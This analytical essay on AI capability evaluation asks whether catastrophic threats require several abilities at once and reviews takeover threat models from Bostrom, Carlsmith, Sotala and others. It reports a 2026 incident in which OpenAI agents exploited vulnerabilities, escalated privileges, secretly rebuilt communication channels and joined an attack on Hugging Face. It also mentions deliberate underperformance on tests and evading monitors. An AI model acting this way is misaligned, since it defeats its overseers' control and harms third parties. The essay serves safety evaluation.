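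A second threat may call for the opposite ranking. Suppose a skilled human team does its own planning but needs help with a weapon design that requires scores of 90 in knowledge and maths. Only B qualifies, so an index for this threat must rank B above C. Because the takeover threat requires C above B, no single ranking can serve for both.

How often a cut-off on the mean fails depends on how uneven real systems are in the abilities a particular threat requires.

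### Five proposals, 2014 to 2025

Researchers were listing dangerous abilities long before current models existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which abilities would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's six "superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
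- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware and money, and also for escaping human control
- technology research, for creating military force or surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, so the threshold rises as everyone else improves.

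An AI does not need all six abilities at the start, because one skill can produce others. An AI that is very good at AI research might give itself social skills. In the takeover that Bostrom describes, the AI first improves itself, perhaps acquiring whichever superpowers it lacks, then prepares in secret and acts. It may need several abilities by the time it acts but only one at the start, when a test would find a very lopsided system. A commenter on the reading guide suggests that an AI could also use extreme skill at manipulation to get human AI researchers to help.

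In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) states the threat as three properties that a system must have together. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model fairly accurately represents the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request, but doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions, doesn't engage in agentic planning.

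Different abilities could satisfy the first property, since Carlsmith doesn't specify which powerful tasks the system must be good at. A superhuman hacker and a superhuman propagandist could both qualify. Carlsmith includes the other two properties because a system that plans, and understands what power would let it do, may have a reason to seek power. These two properties bear on why a system would try as well as on whether it would succeed, and they are not quite prerequisites in the sense of steps an attack would fail without.

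Carlsmith deliberately sets the threshold to include some systems that might not be very threatening, and describes it as closer to "necessary" than "sufficient". Carlsmith has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both, and doubts one exists. The AND/OR form suggests why. In the takeover example, neither hacking nor persuasion is necessary, because each belongs to only one route, and the planning that both routes share isn't sufficient. A single list of minimum scores therefore can't be both necessary and sufficient, but a statement that includes both routes can be.

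A catastrophe would also require much more than a system with the three properties. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Carlsmith raised the second estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The chance of catastrophe is lower because it also depends on other questions, such as whether anyone would deploy misaligned systems and whether people could correct the problem.

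Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that superintelligence is the wrong threshold for concern. People worry about a superintelligence because it is assumed to have the abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and discusses three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. A system only has to be strong in the abilities that a harm requires, as C is. This answers the common objection that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because intelligence has many dimensions.

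Sotala also objects to relying on one detailed takeover story, because critics can rightly point out that every extra detail makes it less likely. The alternative is to list the ways each stage could happen. An AI might escape its developers' control by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. Or its owners might release it, to make money or because they trust it, in which case it needs neither ability. Or it might stay confined while a company follows its advice so faithfully that the AI is effectively in charge.

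The required levels also depend on the world around the system. For example, an AI must be better at biological attack if the world is better at biological defence. Sotala adds that an AI might act before it is likely to succeed if it expects a rival AI to move first, because waiting could make its chances even worse. Several weak systems might each try and fail, and still do catastrophic damage before people contained them.

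Shevlane and colleagues come closest to giving evaluators a checklist. Their nine dangerous capabilities are planning, persuasion, cyber-offence, self-proliferation, deception, political strategy, acquiring weapons, AI development and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. They leave out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, though these may be relevant. They also note that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks.

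Shevlane and colleagues list nine abilities but don't specify how strong each must be or how they would combine to cause harm. They leave it to further research to find the most dangerous of the 502 possible combinations of two or more. Some entries also overlap. Self-proliferation includes escaping by exploiting a software vulnerability, which is a form of cyber-offence, or by corrupting an engineer, which probably takes persuasion. An evaluator who treated self-proliferation, cyber-offence and persuasion as separate prerequisites would count some skills twice.

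Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI by what they could accomplish. A Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A Cyberwarfare AI can design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A Self-Sustaining AI can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A system meets one of these definitions once it is capable of the dangerous achievement described, but evaluators still have to work out which abilities it would need.

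AI could reach any of the three thresholds before or after AGI. Most well-educated adults can't engineer a pathogen or shut down a power grid, so an AI could match them and score 100% on the AGI Score without being able to do either. A specialised system could also reach one of the thresholds while scoring zero for hearing or music.

| Proposal | What a system needs together | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|
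| Bostrom | no fixed set, perhaps one superpower that produces others | control of the world |
| Carlsmith | advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | permanent disempowerment of humanity |
| Sotala | the crucial capabilities for a given route | from ten million deaths to world domination |
| Shevlane and colleagues | a profile sufficient for extreme harm, often with several dangerous capabilities | for example, tens of thousands of deaths |
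| Hendrycks and colleagues | whatever the named achievement takes | pandemic, infrastructure attack or indefinite survival |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the different harms in the last column. The death tolls that Sotala and Shevlane et al. have in mind differ by a factor of hundreds, and a smaller harm will usually take fewer abilities, or lower levels of them. A list of required abilities is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the harm.

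### Recent accounts of losing control

More recent work has focused on loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. This is evidence of progress towards the full set, but not that any model had all of them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the International AI Safety Report as warning that control may be lost if systems become able to evade oversight and execute long-term plans, among other things. Several different skills could meet the oversight requirement alone, since a system might evade oversight by disabling a monitor, lying to the people who read its output, or noticing when nobody is watching.

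Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the autonomous route to catastrophe along five dimensions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Autonomy and access depend largely on deployment, so a developer can reduce them without making the model less capable. Sienicki and Sienicki say that not every catastrophe requires all five. A system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and a single action could do great harm without long operation or sophisticated planning.

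They also separate the possible outcomes. Evidence that AI could wreck the global economy doesn't show that it could kill everyone, because people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An argument that AI could cause extinction has to cover what would happen to the survivors. People could also be permanently disempowered without an attack, if they handed over one decision after another and lost any realistic way to take them back.

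In a 2025 essay in Scientific American, a scientist at the research organisation RAND wrote about a project that began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team's main conclusion was that it is very hard for AI to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this conclusion "vastly overconfident". It suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they didn't resist, or steal money from banks and hire people to do whatever it couldn't.

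Proposing extra routes is a fair response, since anyone who argues that a threat is out of reach has to rule out every route. But each new route has its own requirements. Manipulating most of the world's population without anyone organising resistance would take far more persuasive skill than recruiting a few helpers, and the post describes its scenarios as speculative. It shows that the case against extinction may be incomplete, but not that an AI could meet the requirements.

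### Planning, persuasion and cyber skill

The abilities in the A, B and C example match three of Bostrom's superpowers: strategizing, social manipulation and hacking. An AI trying to gain lasting control of computers would use each for a different task.

Cyber skill lets a system break into other machines and helps it stay hidden there. Shevlane and colleagues include in this skill the ability to evade automated detection and human responders while pursuing a specific objective.

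A system can use persuasion to get help from people, who might open an account, approve a payment or decide not to investigate. Shevlane and colleagues list deception as a separate ability, which includes predicting how a lie will affect someone and keeping track of what to withhold. Getting an employee to share a password takes persuasion and usually deception, while explaining away strange network traffic is mostly deception. An evaluator who labeled both tasks "persuasion" and tested only whether a model could change people's political opinions might learn little about its ability to do either.

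A system needs planning to put these actions in a workable order and change them when something goes wrong. A system that is good at hacking and persuasion but poor at planning might break into a company and win over an employee, then use its access so carelessly that defenders shut it out before the employee has done anything useful.

Not every harm takes all three. The levels in this table are invented, like the systems' scores.

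| Scenario | Planning | Persuasion | Cyber skill | Systems that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a file in one afternoon | 20 | none | 75 | B |
| Gain lasting control of computers with people's help | 60 | 60 | 60 | A and C |
| Gain power as a company's trusted adviser | 60 | 70 | none | A |

The second scenario needs all three abilities because it lasts a long time, defenders respond, and the system depends on people's help. Without any one of these conditions, the scenario may require fewer abilities. For example, if the system could get everything it needed through machines alone, it would not need persuasion, though it would probably need more cyber skill to replace human help.

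Suppose this machine-only route requires scores of at least 60 in planning and 90 in cyber skill. None of A, B and C could use it. But a system that scores 30 in knowledge, 30 in maths, 70 in planning, 10 in persuasion and 95 in cyber skill could use it, even though its mean score is only 47. Adding this route to the threat model means that this system also counts as dangerous, while any system that already counted as dangerous still does.

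The 2026 OpenAI incident resembled the machine-only route in its early steps. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves higher privileges and moved from system to system. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

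CSIS's account doesn't mention the agents persuading anyone. A developer who waited for strong persuasion scores before taking precautions would have been unprepared for this attack. The agents might still have needed persuasion to keep control for longer. The incident also shows why evaluators may need to check whether a group of systems has all the required abilities between them, since agents that can work together don't each need every ability.

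The adviser scenario comes from Sotala. Google follows a strategy AI's advice, grows more powerful, and gradually starts to take questionable actions that increase its power. The early stages take judgement and persuasion but no hacking, although in Sotala's version the AI eventually writes code that sabotages other companies' AI projects, which would add cyber skill to the list. The scenario might require a persuasion score below the table's 70, because people often accept an AI's suggestions without much persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The participants were labelling data, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about executives.

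The gradual takeover Sotala describes may not require a high level of any of the three abilities. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it well, until society can't manage without them. No system has to break in or persuade anyone. How far this goes depends largely on how many kinds of work AI can do, so a broad average of AI abilities may be a reasonable guide to this threat.

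## When one ability can stand in for another

A list of minimum scores assumes that a route to harm fails if the system misses any one of them. The main objection is that the system may not need every ability itself. It might find a substitute, use a tool or a human helper, work with other systems, or improve itself until it reaches the minimum.

### Money and access in place of skill

A system that is bad at persuasion could pay people instead of convincing them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, the reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that an AI with a lot of money and no more social skill than a person could get human AI researchers to help it. The AI could get the money through hacking or economically productive work. If it used hacking, its cyber skill would make up for weak persuasion.

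The substitute has its own requirements. In the invented example of an AI gaining lasting control of computers with people's help, the route required 60 in each of planning, persuasion and cyber skill. Suppose a second route relies on stolen money. It still requires 60 in planning but only 30 in persuasion, and it requires 75 in cyber skill because the system has to steal the money and hide the theft. A system that scores 65 in planning, 35 in persuasion and 80 in cyber skill can use only the second route, while one that scores 60 in all three can use only the first.

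Money can't replace every use of persuasion. If a security team has noticed strange network traffic, an AI system has to convince the team that nothing is wrong, and offering a bribe could easily confirm the team's suspicions.

Access can replace a skill more completely than another ability can. Sotala points out that human-level intelligence is enough to do enormous damage, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI given that authority would not need to gain it by hacking or persuasion. In a more ordinary case, an agent whose developer gives it administrator rights on a network does not need the cyber skill to obtain them. The capability score needed for a given route to harm therefore depends partly on the system's permissions.

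### Tools and human helpers

Tools can also make up for a missing ability. For example, a model with no long-term memory can work from notes, a workaround called a "capability contortion." The system must still choose when to use the tool and detect when the result is wrong.

People can also supply abilities that AI agents lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of agents that hand narrow, specialised or physical tasks to human workers. It argues that such a group could still count as a general AI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. For threat models, it is useful to distinguish whether the agents or a person is in charge. Agents in charge need to be able to plan, recruit helpers and check their work, while the helpers supply the other abilities. If a person is in charge, the threat is misuse, and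 the AI needs only the abilities that the person lacks.

A human helper is less dependable than an ability the system has itself. People ask questions, make mistakes and sometimes report what they see to the police, and a system that can't do a task may be unable to tell whether someone else has done it properly. The helper may also lack the necessary skill. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the participants did the physical work, but the AI's help made no significant difference.

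### Several systems together

Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a "patchwork AGI". In their example of a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce the report even if none of them could do so alone.

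The same thing can happen with a dangerous set of abilities. System B from the earlier example was good at hacking but poor at planning and persuasion. Suppose it works with a new system, D, on the takeover route that requires a score of 60 in each.

| | Planning | Persuasion | Cyber skill | At least 60 in each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 40 | 80 | no |
| D | 70 | 75 | 20 | no |
| B and D together | 70 | 75 | 80 | yes |

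An evaluator who tested B and D separately would clear both. The last row takes the higher of the two scores for each ability. For a group G, the rule is

sᵢ(G) = max sᵢⱼ over all systems j in G,

where sᵢⱼ is system j's score on ability i. Averaging the two systems' scores instead would give 50, 57.5 and 50, and the evaluator would miss the danger.

The rule assumes that the systems can divide the work cleanly, which may not be true. To persuade an engineer in a conversation about a software flaw, D needs to understand the flaw well enough to answer questions. B's knowledge helps only if D can get it and use it in time.

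The rule can also underestimate a group, because many attempts may succeed where one would fail. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 agents finds it is 99.4%. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real gain would be smaller, and it could be zero if the model can't do the task.

There is some evidence that combinations of models matter. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that two models together succeeded 43% of the time on one test of misuse, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The stronger model usually failed because it refused, so the pair combined its skill with the weaker model's willingness to comply, rather than two different skills.

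METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a much larger case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. It also reports that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This is strong evidence that agents can pool effort and information without anyone asking them to, but weaker evidence that they can fill gaps in one another's abilities, as B and D do.

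Tomašev and colleagues expect cooperation to become easier as developers adopt standard ways for agents to communicate. Agents could then find others with the skills they lack, and perhaps buy those skills in a market. They also warn that a network could gain new abilities overnight if someone introduces a better coordinating agent, even though none of its other members has changed. In the example, D's planning makes B dangerous. These are predictions rather than measurements, and high costs of connecting agents could delay these changes.

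### Acquiring what is missing

Bostrom's argument about intelligence amplification goes further, because the system itself acquires the missing abilities. *Superintelligence* distinguishes what a system can do now from what it could do after developing further. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier part of the reading guide, Bostrom calls these "direct reach" and "indirect reach". Most tests measure direct reach. Bostrom claims that a system good enough at improving AI would have nearly every other intellectual ability within its indirect reach.

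The argument has four premises:

1. A system becomes better than its human developers at improving AI.
2. Each improvement helps it make the next one, and this continues long enough to matter.
3. The process can produce the particular abilities that the system lacks.
4. The system has the time, computing power and freedom to do this before anyone stops it.

If all four are true, a system could start with one item on a threat's list and finish with all of them.

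The first premise treats improving AI as a single ability, but AI research includes choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in 2026 that faster coding can raise total output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and the other half can't go any faster. Making coding ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

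1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8,

and even instant coding would only double its speed. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. In any case, the limit applies only while AI can't speed up the other work. The premise may well come true, but it would take several abilities together, so intelligence amplification is partly a capability conjunction itself.

Thorstad (2024) challenges the second premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, then grows so much faster that it passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18 and heads towards infinity. Thorstad objects that good ideas usually become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion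 inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by spending far more on research.

These examples involve human researchers, whose numbers don't grow just because they make a discovery. With a self-improving AI, each success could add to the research effort, and progress speeds up if that effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next step. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research it can do per month. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. If each requires only 1.5 times as much, the second takes 9 months and the third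 6.75, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. Thorstad's evidence shows that the difficulty rises, but not which of these cases applies to AI.

But a system may become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. B would qualify for the takeover route if it raised its planning score from 30 to 60 and its persuasion score from 40 to 60. A few ordinary rounds of improvement could be enough for that, and Thorstad's objection to a thousandfold increase does little to rule it out.

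The third premise depends on what "intelligence" means. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses the word in three ways: the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. If intelligence is a single quantity, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, persuasion should improve along with other abilities. Otherwise, a system could become much better at planning and remain unpersuasive.

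Bostrom's argument can hold despite this objection, because the system could work on persuasion deliberately, as a developer would. But it would need some way to tell whether it was improving. Toner's point about training applies here, because a computer can check a proof or a program, but a system learning to deceive a security team would need people to practise on or a good simulation of them. The third premise is therefore plausible, but the system would probably gain some abilities much later than others.

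Developers can influence the fourth premise most. Improving an AI takes computing power and many experiments, and a developer who monitors both has a chance to notice the attempt. But the system may not have to hide anything, because developers already want better models and might use it to build a successor with exactly the abilities it lacks.

Even a system with new abilities might not gain as much power as the argument suggests. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis noted that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant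 and a mouse.

The argument gives evaluators a good reason to test skill at AI research separately, and to be less reassured by a system's failures in persuasion or planning if it is good at improving AI. It doesn't establish that skill at AI research is enough for a takeover.

### Could one ability be enough?

Some people think an AI would need only one superhuman ability, as long as it was the right one, such as persuasion, hacking or some kind of engineering. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worries about an AI that only trades shares, but does it so well that it collects trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would shut down electronic trading before it let one trader become so dominant.

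As the reply shows, the single-ability view tends to leave out other people's reactions. The trader needs only trading skill to make the money, but it can keep the money only if other people don't or can't react. It might have to hide its gains or win political support, which take different abilities. It could try to buy those abilities, but only if it had enough time before the markets closed.

Bostrom's "wise singleton" is an agent that has no opponents and is patient, internally coordinated and careful about existential risks. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom as saying that such an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with fairly modest abilities, perhaps strong in only a few narrow areas. With no opponents and plenty of time, it could develop or build whatever it lacked. A misaligned AI on a company's servers would have opponents as soon as someone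 noticed it, so a missing ability would matter much more.

A more general reply is that nobody knows which threats truly require several abilities at once. Planning, persuasion and cyber skill may all seem necessary only because nobody has thought of a way to do without one of them. But a route that seems to need just one ability may also depend on others that people forget to list because nearly all humans have them. A single ability could be enough for some threats, but that claim needs a worked-out route for each threat, as does the claim that several abilities are required.

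### What remains of the conjunctive approach

Substitutes make a threat model longer, but they don't change its AND/OR form. Each one adds another sufficient set of abilities, as the route that uses stolen money does in the takeover example. Averaging, by contrast, lets any strength offset any weakness. Cyber skill can make up for weak persuasion if there is money to steal and someone willing to accept it as payment. Skill at writing poetry would count as a substitute only if someone described how it would help.

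Sienicki and Sienicki say that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that an analyst must examine the alternatives before making claims about overall risk. A low score on one ability is therefore reassuring only after an evaluator has searched for substitutes for that ability.

The evaluator also has to assess the system as people deploy it, including its tools, money, permissions, human contacts and any other systems it can reach. Deciding which other systems to include is difficult. If the group includes every AI on the internet, it will have almost every ability that any AI has, and the evaluator will hardly ever clear a system. If it includes only one model, the evaluator will miss pairs like B and D. A sensible group would include the systems that can realistically communicate and cooperate, but the July 2026 agents communicated even though OpenAI had meant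 to keep them apart.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This monitoring would have to continue after release, because a model that was safe when its developer tested it in isolation could later become part of a much more capable group.

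## How far lists of required abilities can be trusted

A list of required abilities is useful only if scores on those abilities predict whether a system can do a task that needs several of them. Nobody can run a catastrophe as a test, so most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions and ordinary work tasks.

### Predicting success from a profile

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for rating what a question requires. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover knowledge of broad fields, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Each scale has a written guide describing its levels, from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings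 agreed well with those of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers about half the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the average requirement is 1.25, but they predict that the system will fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

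Profiles can also explain results that look contradictory. In the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a small DeepSeek model's results on several benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. The model scored 61.8% on a set of easier olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1% on graduate-level science questions, which took less reasoning but required scientific knowledge that it lacked.

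Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models and trained a separate predictor for each model on its successes and failures. They measured the predictors' accuracy with AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

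| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required levels, with a flexible statistical model | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Required levels, with a simple weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The question's text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only how unusual, long and hard to guess it was | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
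| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The required levels were most useful on new benchmarks, which are the closest of the three cases to an untested threat. Beating the average score is only a modest achievement, because an average gives every question the same chance of success and so can't separate easy questions from hard ones. Three surface features that don't measure any cognitive ability also did quite well.

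A stronger alternative to the profile would be a single ability score combined with the difficulty of each task. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four coding benchmarks, giving each agent one ability score and estimating each new task's difficulty from its description, code and tests. This method predicted success significantly better than assuming that an agent would succeed at its usual rate. The study didn't compare one ability with several, but its results suggest that one score can give useful predictions when the tasks are similar and someone can estimate how hard they are.

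### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied a similar method to jobs. They estimated the profiles of six Google and OpenAI models from about 19,500 test questions. They also asked 410 employees to choose their five most important work activities and, for each one, to divide 100 points among the five abilities it needed most.

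To work out a model's abilities from its answers, they had to assume how abilities combine. They used a soft minimum, which lies between the average and the minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) ln[(1/K) Σ exp(−τmₖ)].

Here the margin mₖ is the model's ability k minus the level the question requires, K is the number of abilities required, and α is a constant. The chance of success is σ(z), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. When τ is close to 0, z depends on the average margin, and when τ is very large, it depends on the smallest one.

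Suppose a model exceeds two requirements by 3 and misses another by 3, and α is 0. Averaging gives a 73% chance of success, the minimum gives 5%, and the soft minimum with τ = 1 gives 13%.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 by simulating 20 agents with known abilities and checking how well they could estimate those abilities from the agents' answers. For the ability that was hardest to estimate, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.76, compared with 0.61 under averaging. However, they used the same rule to generate the answers as to analyse them, so the simulation shows that the method works if abilities combine this way, but not that they do so in real tasks.

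The final suitability scores combine the estimated abilities with the employees' weights, using a geometric mean. They rank models for each activity but don't give a probability of success. Prunty and colleagues did not check the scores against actual work, so the study doesn't measure how accurately a profile predicts job performance.

The ranking hardly changed between activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 and Gemini 3 Flash came second, so an employer using one overall score would have reached nearly the same conclusions. Prunty and colleagues attribute the stable ranking to a shared core of abilities, such as planning, language and memory, that almost all work requires. This is some evidence for using general scores to assess models for ordinary jobs, but a threat that depends on an unusual combination of abilities could easily produce a different ranking.

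### Does one weakness ruin the whole task?

The ADeLe predictors in the table learned from each model's past answers, so they didn't have to compare its ability profile with the requirements directly. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that makes this comparison without training. It turns each gap between ability and requirement into a probability, then combines the probabilities with a generalized mean. The AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.74 with an ordinary average, 0.74 with a geometric mean and 0.76 with a mean between the two. These results are so close that they provide little evidence about whether a model's strengths make up for its weaknesses.

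Even the geometric mean gives a much higher result than a true AND rule. For the system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67% and their geometric mean is 52%. An AND rule with independent steps would multiply them, which gives 7%.

Ordinary test data often can't settle whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) notes that earlier research found that models that assume it can and models that assume it can't gave quite similar estimates of people's skills. Both kinds of model predict success when every ability is high and failure when every ability is low. They disagree mainly about test-takers who are strong in some abilities and weak in others, who matter most here but may be rare in the data.

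The clearest evidence for an AND rule, where strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, comes from planning puzzles. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested small open language models on 1,040 problems. A statistical model with one planning ability predicted 84.7% of held-out results correctly. Adding a second ability that could offset the first left this figure unchanged, while making both abilities necessary raised it slightly, to 86.1%.

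Huang and colleagues interpret one of these abilities as working out what an action would do, and the other as working out which goals are reachable and which steps are unavoidable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. An evaluator who listed "planning" as a single prerequisite might therefore average two abilities that a threat requires separately.

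### From test questions to threats

The ADeLe results show that measured abilities can help predict success on unfamiliar questions, but those questions did not involve many steps or people trying to stop the system, as loss of control would. Very few of the questions were at level 5 or above, and only about 300 involved understanding other people's minds, the ability closest to persuasion and deception.

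The predictions were also less accurate on new benchmarks, where a threat analyst would need them most. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model tested, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the scales. This evidence supports using a profile to decide what to test for a threat, but not treating a predicted failure as proof that a system is harmless.

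### Multiplying the chances

A long list can make a catastrophe look much less likely than it is. Suppose a threat requires three abilities, and each has a 50% chance of existing by some date. The chance that all three exist by then is 0.5³ = 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they always arrive together.

The truth probably lies in between. We can represent each ability by a normally distributed score that must exceed its median. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the chance that all three exceed their medians is

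1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8, this is about 35%. The difference is much larger for longer lists:

| Correlation | Three abilities | Ten abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 23% |
| 1 (arrive together) | 50% | 50% |

If an analyst broke a threat into ten required abilities instead of three, gave each a 50% probability and treated them as independent, the estimate would be 128 times lower, even though the analyst had learned nothing new about AI.

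The general factor in benchmark scores is a reason to expect a positive correlation, but we can't put its size directly into this formula. Benchmark correlations describe differences between existing models, whereas the forecast depends on how our uncertainties about future abilities are related. For example, faster growth in computing power could make all three abilities arrive sooner.

A better method is to estimate the chance of each ability given that the earlier ones on the list exist. With a correlation of 0.8, the first has a 50% chance, the second has about an 80% chance if the first exists, and the third has about an 87% chance if both exist. Multiplying these gives the same 35%. The opposite mistake is to assume that all the abilities arrive together, which would hide a real bottleneck. If one necessary ability has only a 5% chance of existing by the date, the chance of having all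 three can't be more than 5%.

### Abilities that tests miss

Test errors also accumulate as the list of required abilities grows. Suppose a system has all three abilities, but each test has an independent 10% chance of missing the ability it measures. All three tests will then be positive 73% of the time (0.9³), so an evaluator who needs three positive results to flag the system will wrongly clear it 27% of the time. With ten abilities, that rises to 65%.

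If the errors have a common cause, such as a model deliberately underperforming on everything, the evaluator may miss all three abilities at once. The chance of wrongly clearing the system is then only 10%, but repeating the tests won't reduce it. If the errors are independent, the chance is 27%, but running each test twice would reduce it to about 3%.

Choosing the wrong test is another source of error. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks against what their makers said they measured, and nine were not adequately sensitive to any of the claimed abilities. A medical calculation benchmark, for instance, mainly tested whether a model could pay attention to a lot of information. A low score on a test labelled "planning" could also reflect a weakness in something other than planning.

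One remedy is to add a safety margin by setting the cut-off below the required score. In the invented takeover example, the route required a score of 60 in each of planning, persuasion and cyber skill. Suppose measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. A system that truly scores 60 on all three would reach a cut-off of 60 on every test only 12.5% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would raise that to 93%, but a system with true scores of 50 would then cause a false alarm 12.5% of the time.

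The evaluator could also require at least two negative results before clearing a system. With three tests, each with an independent 10% chance of missing an ability the system has, this would reduce the chance of wrongly clearing a capable system from 27% to 2.8%. But some systems that lack only one ability would no longer be cleared.

If nobody has tested a system for an ability, it is safer to assume the system has it. Otherwise, a developer could make a system look safer by leaving out a test. This rule doesn't require testing every ability, because showing that a system lacks one ability needed for every known route to harm is enough to rule out those routes.

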